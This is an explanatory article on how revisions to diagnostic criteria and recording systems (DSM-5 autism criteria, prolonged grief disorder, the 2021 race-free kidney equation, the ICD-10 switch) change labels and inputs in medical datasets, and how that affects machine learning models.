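Several teams applied both DSM-IV and DSM-5 to the same children, with widely different results. In *Application of DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder to Three Samples*, Huerta and colleagues used stored research data on 4,453 children with a DSM-IV diagnosis and found that over 90% met the new criteria. Taheri (2014) describes an earlier review of the files of 131 children, in which only 62% met the new criteria. In *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study*, psychologists assessed 176 children under both editions. Of the 98 who had a diagnosis under DSM-IV, 65 also had one under DSM-5, and no child had a diagnosis under DSM-5 alone.

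The CDC has the largest set of reread files. It runs a network of sites that count autistic children by collecting their school and medical evaluations. In the years discussed here, its clinicians decided from the text of those evaluations whether each child met the criteria. Baio and colleagues reported 2014 data on eight-year-olds. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* covers the same year, and *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status* covers 2012 files from the Atlanta site.

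| Children | How the team applied DSM-5 | Had the old label | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three research samples | Stored interviews and observations | 4,453 | Over 90% |
| File review described by Taheri | Clinic files | 131 | 62% |
| Social Spectrum Study | Assessment by psychologists | 98 | 66% |
| CDC, aged eight, 2014 | Files, or an existing diagnosis | 4,658 | 91% |
| CDC, aged four, 2014 | Files, or an existing diagnosis | 1,208 | 81% |
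| CDC, Atlanta, 2012 | Files, or an existing diagnosis | About 770 | 92% |

Children with PDD-NOS lost the diagnosis most often. In the Social Spectrum Study, only 5 of 32 kept it, compared with 56 of 61 children with autistic disorder. Taheri reports similar rates, 18% for PDD-NOS and 82% for autistic disorder, and found that the children who still qualified had lower cognitive scores and more severe autism.

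Huerta's team found much smaller losses even among children with Asperger's disorder or PDD-NOS, partly because it counted symptoms leniently. It matched the new criteria to items in a long parent interview and counted a symptom as present at any score above zero. Applied to the parents' answers alone, the DSM-5 criteria wrongly included 37% of the children with other conditions in one sample and 51% in another. The old PDD-NOS criteria wrongly included 64% and 80%, so the revision did make the diagnosis more specific. But with so lenient a count, the retention rate of over 90% is weak evidence of how many children would keep their diagnosis in a busy clinic.

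*Autism in DSM-5*, a 2013 review that considers the new concept narrower than the old one, says that ordinary practitioners are unlikely to have had extensive training in the research instruments. In The Transmitter's *Proposed guidelines won't miss autism cases, study says*, one researcher proposed looking for a quicker tool that needs less expertise, without changing the criteria.

The studies also differ on which criterion excludes children. In Huerta's samples, 320 children with an old diagnosis didn't meet the social criteria, and 75 didn't meet the criterion for repetitive behavior. In the Social Spectrum Study, the children who lost the diagnosis stood out for having few repetitive behaviors. A developer therefore can't assume that one kind of child left the category, because which children left depends on how the clinic collected its evidence.

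### A clause that keeps the old definition in force

Under DSM-5, anyone with an established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or PDD-NOS automatically qualifies for autism spectrum disorder. Baio and colleagues explain that this rule was meant to maintain continuity of diagnoses and services. Families had feared that their children would lose support at school.

For a dataset, the clause means that two definitions remain in the labels by design. If g₅(Z) is 1 when a person's behavior meets the DSM-5 criteria, and E is 1 when the person already had a DSM-IV diagnosis, the label is

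Y = 1 if g₅(Z) = 1 or E = 1

Suppose two children behave identically, and both meet the old criteria for PDD-NOS but not the new criteria for autism spectrum disorder. If one was diagnosed in 2012 and the other first saw a clinician in 2014, only the first has a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder today. Both labels are correct under DSM-5, but no amount of behavioral data would let a model predict the difference. A model could learn it from year of birth, even though that has nothing to do with autism.

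The CDC's version of the rule followed the clause and counted any autism diagnosis in a child's file, under either edition. Of the 4,498 eight-year-olds who met it in 2014, 681 (15%) qualified through a diagnosis alone, because their files did not describe enough of the required behavior. The DSM-5 count was 3% below the DSM-IV-TR count, but would have been 18% below without these children.

The new criteria would not have excluded all 681 children. A clinician may have seen behavior that was left out of the report, which is the CDC's second reason for accepting existing diagnoses. The effect of the new criteria is clearer among children without any earlier autism diagnosis or school classification, because no clause exempted them. In that group, the DSM-5 count was 47% lower. In Atlanta, agreement between the two editions fell from 0.80 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the team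 left out DSM-5 cases based only on a previous diagnosis.

Missing protection probably also explains part of the larger loss among four-year-olds, since fewer of them have had time to get a diagnosis.

Young children's records no longer mix DSM-IV and DSM-5 diagnoses, because an eight-year-old in 2026 was born five years after DSM-5 came out. Adults will carry DSM-IV diagnoses in their records for decades. The CDC's reviewers recorded whether each child qualified by behavior, by diagnosis or by both. A developer with that column can separate the two definitions, but most hospital databases hold only the diagnosis.

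### Relabelling by rereading

To apply DSM-5 to its 2014 files, the CDC had to write a new coding scheme and have trained clinicians review the evaluations again. The CDC had to drop 19% of the children from the comparison because of delays in the computer systems for the new scheme.

Someone rereading an old file can only find what the earlier evaluator wrote down. Sensory reactions are the clearest example of this problem. A psychologist in 2008 might well have noticed that a girl covered her ears whenever a hand dryer started, but this was not one of the 12 symptoms, so there was less reason to put it in the report. Someone who rereads the file for DSM-5 finds one repetitive behavior instead of the two required and marks her as not autistic. SOFA-2 labels have the same problem when nobody measured urine output, but the missing measurement shows up as an empty field. If a written report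 doesn't mention a behavior, it may have been absent, or nobody may have asked about it.

Clinicians also disagree about the same file. Under DSM-IV-TR, pairs of CDC clinicians reached the same decision 89.1% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77. Under DSM-5, the figures were 92.3% and 0.84. The kappa between the two definitions was 0.85, so changing the edition altered the label about as often as changing the clinician did, though the retained diagnoses raise that 0.85. When a child's label changes on rereading, it is hard to know whether the criteria or the clinician made the difference.

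A developer who wants to measure the effect of a revision should therefore have some files read twice under the *same* edition and use the disagreement between the two readings as a baseline. It also helps to have files read under both editions, which the CDC continued to do for a while after it switched. *Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports that in 2016, four sites reviewed at least half their records under both the old and new criteria.

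### The CDC's text classifiers

Clinicians at the CDC's Georgia site had 1,152 evaluations to read for 2000 and 9,811 for 2010, and they spent 45 to 60 minutes on each child. In *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm for the Surveillance of Autism*, Maenner, Yeargin-Allsopp and colleagues (2016) tried to automate the decision about whether a child met the criteria for autism. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the evaluations of 1,162 children from 2008. The inputs were counts of 90 words and short phrases, narrowed down from 13,135. The labels were the clinicians' decisions under DSM-IV-TR.

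The algorithm agreed with the clinicians on 86.5% of 1,450 children from 2010 and had an AUROC of 0.932. Two clinicians agreed with each other 90.7% of the time. Processing the text took about three minutes, and classifying all the children then took one second.

Lee, Maenner and Heilig (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning algorithms for the surveillance of autism*, compared eight methods on Georgia files from 2006, 2008 and 2010. The best reached 87.6%, barely ahead of the random forest at 87.1%, and neural networks did no better. The team split the files at random instead of by year, so the comparison does not test how well a model works on files from later years. The paper came out six years after DSM-5 but used only DSM-IV-TR labels.

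Maenner's team warned in their 2016 paper that DSM-5 could change both the words evaluators use and the CDC's own definition of a case. The CDC's definition did change, and by more than a switch of editions. Maenner, Shaw and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* that for 2018 the CDC stopped having clinicians judge behavior from the files. Instead, a child counted as a case if the records held a written autism diagnosis, a school classification of autism or an autism billing code. About 86% of the children who met either the previous definition or the new one met both.

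The label the classifiers had been trained to reproduce no longer existed. No one seems to have tested the old algorithm against the new definition, but the 2016 paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate. It reports how many children in each group, such as those the algorithm wrongly flagged, already had an autism diagnosis or school classification. Counting those children as the cases gives the following results.

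| 2010 files, same algorithm | Clinicians' decision (DSM-IV-TR) | Recorded diagnosis or school classification |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the label | 754 | About 694 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 88% |
| Precision | 89% | 86% |
| Agreement | 86.5% | 87.6% |

About 172 children, or 12%, change label, yet the old algorithm agrees with the new labels slightly *better* than with the ones it trained on. (The calculation leaves out billing codes, so the true 2018 rule would add a few more cases.)

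The most important term the algorithm had learned was "autism". It flagged 92% of the cases who already had a diagnosis or school classification, but only 42% of the 116 clinicians had identified from descriptions of behavior alone. Those 116 were the reason for paying clinicians to read the files, since a database search can find the rest. Once the CDC stopped counting undiagnosed children, a search for recorded diagnoses was enough, and the algorithm had little remaining use.

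### Datasets that straddle 2013

The 2018 count itself mixes diagnoses made under different editions of the DSM. It covered children born in 2010 and accepted any diagnosis since birth. A child diagnosed at two was probably assessed under DSM-IV-TR and one diagnosed at five under DSM-5, but the case definition does not distinguish between them.

Brain imaging datasets have the same problem. The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange pools scans from many laboratories, and developers often use it to train autism classifiers. Its first release, in 2012, records diagnoses by DSM-IV-TR. The second, in 2016, has separate fields for DSM-IV-TR and DSM-5 diagnoses. A team that merges the releases into one column of "autism" and "control" loses the record of which edition each diagnosis was based on.

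Some developers have kept using the old categories. *Machine Learning Differentiation of Autism Spectrum Sub-Classifications* describes a model that sorts people into the DSM-IV subtypes, ten years after DSM-5 abolished them. This is reasonable if the labels come from actual DSM-IV assessments, but clinicians who follow DSM-5 will not produce new subtype labels to check the model against.

No team appears to have published a test of an autism model trained on one edition's labels and scored on the other's. The CDC's files from 2014, which were reviewed under both editions, would suit such a test well because the text is the same and only the edition differs.

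According to the same paper, a new diagnosis can also change what happens to the people who receive it. DSM-IV did not allow a person to be diagnosed with both autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). DSM-5 does, which made it possible to treat both, and the paper suggests that this may have improved patients' outcomes. If so, the records of a child with both conditions will show different prescriptions and test scores after 2013 than a similar child's records did before. Updating the diagnosis in the earlier child's file would not change the prescriptions and scores that a model takes as inputs.

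### A diagnosis with no past cases

Sometimes a revision creates a disorder, as in 2022, when the text revision of DSM-5 (DSM-5-TR) added prolonged grief disorder for people whose grief remains intense and disabling long after a death. Under the criteria given in *A Web-Based Therapist Training Tutorial on Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy*, at least 12 months after the death, the person must still yearn intensely for the dead person or be preoccupied with them, and have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as emotional numbness or disbelief about the death. The symptoms must have occurred daily for at least the past month.

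*Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* traces the diagnosis to "persistent complex bereavement disorder", which DSM-5 listed in 2013 among conditions for further study. The World Health Organization then accepted prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its disease classification, and the American Psychiatric Association followed. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* describes the overlap between the two versions as moderate. ICD-11 requires only six months since the death, so a widow who meets all the symptom criteria eight months after her husband's death can have the disorder under ICD-11 but not yet under DSM-5-TR.

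Hospital records from before the change contain no positive labels, but the labels should be treated as missing rather than negative. A model trained with them as negatives would learn that nobody had the disorder in 2015 and some people had it in 2023, and anything else that changed between those years, such as a new questionnaire or a new drug, would look like a risk factor. No similar older label can be used instead, because some of these patients will have a code for depression, some will have one for an adjustment disorder, and many will have no code at all.

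Researchers can recalculate labels when the original data happen to include what the new criteria require. Boelen and Lenferink (2021), in *Prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR*, used symptom questionnaires from 306 bereaved adults to study who develops the disorder, and published the results before the manual came out. They could do so because they had the individual symptoms and the time since the death, both of which may be missing from an ordinary medical record. Treml, Brähler and Kersting (2022), in *Prevalence, Factor Structure and Correlates of DSM-5-TR Criteria for Prolonged Grief Disorder*, caution that findings from earlier research may not carry over, because the new criteria differ from the previous ones.

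### The next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the manual's future. They propose that a full assessment have four parts:

- the person's circumstances, including income, culture, daily functioning and quality of life
- biomarkers and other biological factors
- the diagnosis, which a clinician could state at different levels of detail and severity
- symptoms that occur across many disorders

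The papers also suggest a new name, the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. In May, *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2026) treated the renaming as settled. None of the papers contains new criteria for a particular disorder, so developers have nothing to relabel yet.

Recording diagnoses at several levels of detail would help. If a clinician records only the broad category when the evidence is thin, a later change to the subtypes need not affect that label. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists candidate biomarkers that include genetic risk scores and patterns of brain activity in depression. Developers could recheck such values against a new threshold, but very few existing psychiatric records contain a brain scan or a genetic score.

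The definition of autism may well change again. In 2013 critics feared that it had become too narrow, but Carey (2026), in *Has autism spectrum become too wide?*, reports that a leading psychologist wants it overhauled because it includes too many people. The CDC's figures show why the argument reversed. Its count rose from 16.8 per 1,000 eight-year-olds in 2014 to 23.0 in 2018, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the CDC changed its sites and its own case definition in between.

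One proposed answer is a separate category of "profound autism" for people who need the most support, but researchers are already revising its definition. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports that a CDC study in October found fewer cases with a more precise definition that includes adaptive scores, which measure everyday skills such as dressing and communicating. Baio and colleagues noted in 2018 that too few autistic children's records contained these scores for the CDC to rely on them.

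## Kidney function and diagnosis codes, where the recording changed and the patients did not

Chronic kidney disease is a lasting loss of kidney function or lasting damage to the kidneys. Doctors track it by estimating kidney function from a blood test, and in 2021 American kidney specialists replaced the equation used for that estimate. The concept of the disease and the thresholds for each stage stayed the same. American hospitals made a similar change in October 2015, when they began recording diagnoses with a new set of codes. Patients were no sicker or healthier after either change, but the numbers and codes in their records were different.

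### The 2021 kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate is how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires injecting a substance and timing how fast it leaves the blood, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. An estimated rate (eGFR) that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, as does persistent protein in the urine. Stage 3a runs from 45 to 59, stage 3b from 30 to 44 and stage 4 from 15 to 29, and stage 5 is below 15.

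The standard equations come from a research group called CKD-EPI. The group's 2009 equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured filtration rate. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the higher estimate could delay care. In 2021 the group refitted the equation without race, and a task force of two American kidney societies recommended that every US laboratory adopt it immediately.

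*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the new formula in full. If S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, the two versions for anyone with S above κ are:

- 2009: eGFR = 141 × (S/κ)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black
- 2021: eGFR = 142 × (S/κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

When creatinine is below κ, both versions use exponents closer to zero, so the estimate changes less with creatinine. The table applies the formulas to a 60-year-old man with two slightly different blood results.

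| Creatinine | 2009, if he is Black | 2009, if he is not | 2021, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 57.5 |
| 1.35 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.1 |

Under the new equation, the estimated filtration rate (eGFR) of a Black man with a creatinine of 1.40 mg/dL falls below 60, so he can now be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. A man who is not Black and has a creatinine of 1.35 mg/dL rises above 60 and no longer meets the definition of the disease, unless he has protein in his urine.

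Dividing the new formula by the old one shows how much the estimate changes for different patients. For a man who is not Black, the new estimate is about 3% higher at age 30, 6% higher at 60 and 8% higher at 80. The rise is slightly smaller for women. For a Black man of 60, removing the race term lowers the estimate by more than the other changes raise it, so it falls by about 8% overall.

### Who changed stage

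The estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease falls from 29.6 million to 26.9 million under the new equation, according to figures cited in *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. In projections from a national health survey, prevalence rises from 14.3% to 16.3% among Black adults and falls from 11.7% to 10.3% among all other adults. About five other people lose the diagnosis for every Black adult who gains it.

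In a mostly White population, nearly everyone the new equation reclassifies moves to a healthier category. Fu, Coresh and colleagues (2022), in *Removing race from the CKD-EPI equation and its impact on prognosis*, applied both equations to 1.6 million adults in Stockholm. Sweden does not allow the collection of data on race, so the team used the 2009 equation without the race term. The new equation moved 158,944 people, or 9.9%, to a healthier category and nobody to a worse one. Among those in stages 3a to 5, 36.2% moved to a healthier category. The share of the population in those stages fell from 5.1% to 3.8%, and among people aged 65 or older from 21.9% to 16.5%.

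A study in Amsterdam found much less disruption. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* covered 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups. It reported that agreement between the equations on who had chronic kidney disease ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The participants were all 70 or younger, and the study also counted people with protein in their urine, whose diagnosis does not depend on the equation. Those two choices probably explain most of the difference from Stockholm.

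The new equation is not more accurate for everyone. The 2009 equation's estimates were typically 3.7 points above directly measured rates for Black participants and 0.5 above for others. The 2021 equation's estimates are typically 3.6 points too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for others, so the gap between the groups has grown. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney research institute, acknowledges this and notes that a version that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, is more accurate, with errors that differ less between the groups. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues against the change and cites studies from France, China and Korea in which the new equation overestimated kidney function by about two to four times as much as the old one.

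Supporters can reply that the errors are usually small enough for clinical decisions, and that laboratories no longer have to assign patients a race. Hospitals that had deleted the race term from the 2009 equation were underestimating Black patients' kidney function by about 7 points, twice the error of the refitted version. Europe has not followed the United States. The European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. A developer who pools American and European records therefore has two versions of the definition in one column, even if every record is from this year.

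### When the input and the label change together

Many kidney models use eGFR both as an input and to define the outcome they predict, such as whether eGFR will be below 60 in two years. When the laboratory changes its eGFR equation, the input and the outcome both change on the same day.

The changes to the model's input and to the label can partly cancel. A White man of 60 with a steady creatinine of 1.35 used to have an input eGFR of 56.3, and his later result of about 56 gave him a positive label. His input is now 60.1 and his later result is near 60, which makes a negative label more likely. The model predicts a lower risk from the higher eGFR, in line with the new label.

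The cancellation fails when a patient's records span the switch. A Black man whose creatinine stays at 1.40 appears to lose five points of kidney function at the switch. A model that uses the rate of decline as an input will treat him as a patient whose kidneys are failing. Labelling code that reads the laboratory's reports will record a new case of chronic kidney disease. A White man with the same creatinine appears to recover by almost four points.

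Developers can avoid both errors by storing creatinine and calculating eGFR themselves, using the same equation for all dates. The 2021 equation uses only creatinine, age and sex, so old records are as easy to relabel as old blood pressure readings. Databases that kept only the eGFR are harder to relabel, because the developer must first work backwards to the creatinine, which requires knowing which equation the laboratory used and which race it recorded for the patient.

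### The Kidney Failure Risk Equation with new estimates

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation is a widely used model that predicts whether a patient will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. The common version has four inputs: age, sex, eGFR and the amount of albumin (a protein) in the urine. Its developers fitted it on older eGFR estimates. The 2021 revision changes the model's eGFR input but not the definition of its outcome, because the outcome is a treatment rather than a laboratory result.

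In Stockholm, the model ranked patients equally well with either equation. Fu's team measured this with the C-statistic, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, and it was 0.914 with both. Calibration was poor in both cases, with predicted risks well above the observed ones, but it was slightly better with the new equation, probably because higher eGFR values lower the predicted risks.

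*The Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (2023) reports a similar result from a much larger test, with 312,424 patients in 59 cohorts. The model remained accurate and well calibrated overall with the 2021 estimates, but it predicted too little kidney failure among patients with an eGFR of 45 to 59 and, over five years, too much among older adults. A new model that accounted for deaths from other causes and a nonlinear effect of eGFR corrected these errors but did not improve calibration overall.

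Neither result is surprising for White patients. Among people of the same age and sex, the new estimate is close to a fixed multiple of the old one, so a model that ranks them by eGFR will put them in nearly the same order. The order can change between Black patients and others, which makes a mixed population a harder test. I.M. Matters' *Equation for kidney failure risk that excludes race shows better sensitivity, specificity* (2022) describes a study of 3,873 patients, 1,631 of them Black, that used five eGFR equations. The model predicted about equally well with all five. HealthDay (2021) reports that calibration among Black participants improved when the creatinine equation had no race adjustment.

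The choice of equation matters more to doctors who make decisions by stage than to those who use the risk model. Of the people in Stockholm who later needed dialysis or a transplant, 11.6% had moved to a lower-risk stage under the new equation. Their creatinine was the same, but under a rule such as "refer at stage 4", some of them would have been referred later. The risk model uses estimated kidney function as a continuous value, so the same small change has little effect on most patients' predictions.

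### Years added to a waiting list

In the United States, kidney transplant candidates start to accrue waiting time when they begin dialysis, or earlier if their eGFR falls to 20. Waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney. A 50-year-old Black man reached that threshold at a creatinine of 3.81 mg/dL under the 2009 equation but reaches it at 3.56 mg/dL under the 2021 equation, which may be months or years sooner.

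The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, banned race-based estimates for new listings from July 27, 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains how existing listings were then reviewed. From January 5, 2023, every kidney program had a year to check its list for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term, find the laboratory results that proved it, and submit a new start date for their waiting time. Programs also had to notify all their candidates before and after the review.

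This was an official relabelling of past records, on a scale developers rarely attempt. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 51,061 years in total. One woman told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

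The correction seems to have changed who received kidneys. The study that HealthDay describes found an immediate increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. The separate ban on race-based estimates is harder to assess because the two policies overlapped. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. The share of Black candidates who qualified through dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, while the share who already had a qualifying laboratory value when they joined the list rose from 35% to 46%. Black candidates' chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, but Asian candidates' chance rose by as much.

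Missing records limited the relabelling, as they do for anyone who applies new criteria to past cases. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible candidates at one hospital. Only 109 received extra time, and 104 had no usable laboratory documents from the right period. Boston Medical Center, where some of the national study's researchers work, says that transplant centers also differed in how consistently they made the corrections. When a document is missing, the old start date stays in place, and the database alone may not show whether a program checked the candidate's records and found nothing to correct or never found the records.

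OPTN's policy added waiting time for Black candidates and took none away from anyone. A full recalculation would have given some candidates who are not Black a later start date, because most people who are not Black have a higher eGFR under the 2021 equation. A 50-year-old man who is not Black used to qualify at a creatinine of 3.37 and would now have to reach 3.56. The policy is a reasonable way to treat people already waiting for an organ, but it means that the start dates used to model transplant waiting times follow different rules for different patients. Thousands of people also have different waiting times in a 2022 copy of the database than in a 2024 copy, so developers need to record when they took theirs.

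### From 14,000 codes to 70,000

On October 1, 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for recording diagnoses. The American edition grew from about 14,000 diagnosis codes to about 70,000. Federal agencies published conversion tables, the General Equivalence Mappings, but many codes have no single counterpart.

ICD-9, for example, recorded knee pain under 719.46, the code for pain in a joint of the lower leg. ICD-10 has separate codes for pain in the right knee, the left knee and an unspecified knee. All three convert easily to 719.46, but converting old records to the new codes requires the chart, because the old code does not give the side.

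Asthma codes are harder to convert in either direction. ICD-9 divided asthma mainly by cause, such as whether an allergy set it off, while ICD-10 divides it mainly by severity and persistence. Several old codes correspond to several new ones, and no conversion table can supply a patient's severity when the old code records only the cause. A developer can merge all the codes into a single "asthma" category, which keeps the series continuous but loses the detail in both editions.

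A model that learned to identify diabetes by code 250.00 will find none in records after September 2015 unless someone updates it. The model's input for a patient with diabetes will look like the record of someone with no chronic illness, with no error message or empty field to reveal the mistake.

### Two commercial sepsis models, rebuilt

The health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT tested how much this could matter in *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues). They could not obtain the sepsis models sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, or by Dascena, the company behind the simulated revision of 2022. They instead built their own versions from the inputs each company was known to use. The Dascena version used six vital signs and age. The Epic version used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders and nine chronic illnesses taken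 from diagnosis codes.

The data covered about 50,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Each model used 24 hours of records to predict Sepsis-3 six hours ahead. The team trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients without retraining. For each set of inputs, they built a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up a weighted score. They then rebuilt the Epic versions without the nine illnesses. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

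| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic without codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic without codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
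| Dascena, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up performing barely better than chance. Its score fell by 0.204 with diagnosis codes included and by 0.045 without them, so the change of codes accounts for almost four-fifths of the decline. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch to ICD-10 was a major cause of degradation in the Epic-style models.

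That conclusion holds for the neural network but not for the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with the codes and 0.08 without them. The difference makes sense because when every patient's chronic illnesses disappear from the data, the regression's weighted sum loses the same terms for everyone and can still rank patients by the remaining inputs. The neural network combines the illnesses with age and sex in several layers, and a ward of elderly patients with no recorded chronic illness is unlike anything in its training data.

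The usual way of testing a model, which is to mix patients from all years and split them at random, would not have revealed the problem. In that test, the training data included both sets of codes, and the neural network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787, the best result in the study. Even there, the codes added almost nothing, since the version without them scored 0.783.

The rest of the decline came from a change in testing that affected the labels. In the later years, doctors at the hospital took fewer samples for culture in the first ten hours of intensive care. Screening tests for one resistant bacterium fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%. Because Sepsis-3 onset depends partly on the timing of cultures, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's mergers and new partnerships might have changed its patients and practices.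 This part of the shift may therefore reflect both a change in recording and a real change in patients.

These results are weak evidence of how the companies' own products performed. The rebuilt models did not convert the new codes to the old ones, a step any hospital could have added, and nobody retrained them. Epic has since redesigned its model.

### Converted codes still leave a break

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues did convert the codes in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, published in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in 2025. Using 239,246 admissions from the same Boston hospital, they merged the diagnosis codes of both editions into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and did the same for procedure codes. They then trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital, and tested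 every model on every year.

The models did best when the training year and the test year were on the same side of the switch to ICD-10. The switch had changed the meaning of the inputs. A new definition of the outcome cannot explain the result, because death needs no diagnosis code and the death rate stayed stable at about 3%. Some common chapters, including circulatory disease, became less frequent after the switch and others became more frequent, probably because ICD-10 lists some of the same conditions and procedures under different headings.

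The team also tested whether they could have spotted the problem from the data alone, without any model's results. They measured how much the distribution of the data differed from year to year, then used a clustering method to group the years, which separated 2008 to 2014 from 2015 to 2019. Grouping the years by how well the random forest models identified patients who died gave the same split, except that 2014 joined the later group. The match between the two groupings was statistically significant for nearly every performance measure they tried.

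The match is weaker evidence about ICD-10 than it seems. There are only twelve years to group, and any large change at the hospital around 2015 would have split both series at the same point. The database also makes dates less precise to protect privacy, so an admission can be off by a year in either direction. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the break look sharper than it was, though their conclusions held when they used three-year groups. The models also had no vital signs or laboratory results, so they depended on the codes far more than most clinical models do.

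### Different hospitals, different habits

Both of those studies come from one hospital. *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset* (Nelson, Yin and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole US Veterans Affairs system, which has 1,298 facilities. The researchers used the federal conversion tables to group equivalent old and new codes into clusters. If the tables were right and coders followed them, the number of visits in each cluster should have continued smoothly through October 2015.

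To define "smoothly", the team trained a model for each cluster on weekly counts from 2001 up to the switch. Each model predicted the next week's count from the previous twelve weeks, using inputs that included laboratory tests, prescriptions, and numbers of visits and patients. The team classified a cluster as disrupted if the actual count in the first week after the switch differed from the prediction by more than four standard deviations.

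Of the 687 common clusters, 323 (47%) were disrupted. The changes lasted, with the median cluster off by an average of 3.94 standard deviations over the following year. The 47% may be somewhat high, because the team measured normal error on the same weeks it used to train the models, and models usually fit those weeks better than new ones. But people who reviewed 98 of the clusters mostly agreed with the method, which had an AUROC of 0.936 against their judgement.

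The same cluster often rose at one facility and fell at another. Nelson and colleagues compared each facility with its own past, so differences in local disease rates cannot explain this. Coders at different facilities evidently chose different new codes for similar patients. A single national conversion table will therefore leave breaks in some hospitals' data even if it is right on average. A developer with records from 50 hospitals has to check the switch at each one. Nelson and colleagues expect the same questions to return when the United States moves to ICD-11.

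### Telling a recording change from a real one

Suppose a hospital reports that 5.1% of its patients had an eGFR below 60 in 2021 and 4.0% in 2023, after its laboratory changed equations. An analyst who has the creatinine values can separate the two causes:

reported change = (new rule on 2021 records − old rule on 2021 records) + (new rule on 2023 records − new rule on 2021 records)

The first bracket is the recording change, and the second compares two groups of people under the same rule. If the new equation gives 3.8% for the 2021 records, as it did in Stockholm, the recording change is −1.3 points and the remainder is +0.2. Low kidney function became slightly more common while the reported figure fell by more than a fifth. (The remainder can still reflect who gets tested, and not only who is ill.)

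Diagnosis codes rarely allow this calculation, because no program can assign the new code from the old one. A hospital can pay coders to code a sample of charts in both editions, which gives the first bracket directly. Otherwise the analyst has to look for evidence of the disease that doesn't depend on the codes. The invented figures below illustrate two possible explanations for a one-quarter drop in a hospital's asthma codes in October 2015.

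| Weekly count | September | October, if only the coding changed | October, if asthma became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma codes | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Codes for other or unspecified breathing problems | 250 | 348 | 252 |
| Inhaler prescriptions | 900 | 905 | 690 |

In the middle column, almost all the missing cases are recorded under neighboring codes, and doctors prescribe as many inhalers as before. In the last column, the missing cases don't appear under other codes, and inhaler prescriptions fall too. Nelson's models automate this comparison by using laboratory and pharmacy activity at the time to predict how often a code should appear.

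Timing also helps distinguish a change in recording from a change in patients. The prevalence of a chronic disease rarely changes by a quarter in one week, so a change that large on the day new government coding rules take effect is probably due to recording. If hospitals switched on different dates, as laboratories did with the kidney equation, a recording change will follow each hospital's own date, whereas an outbreak will not.

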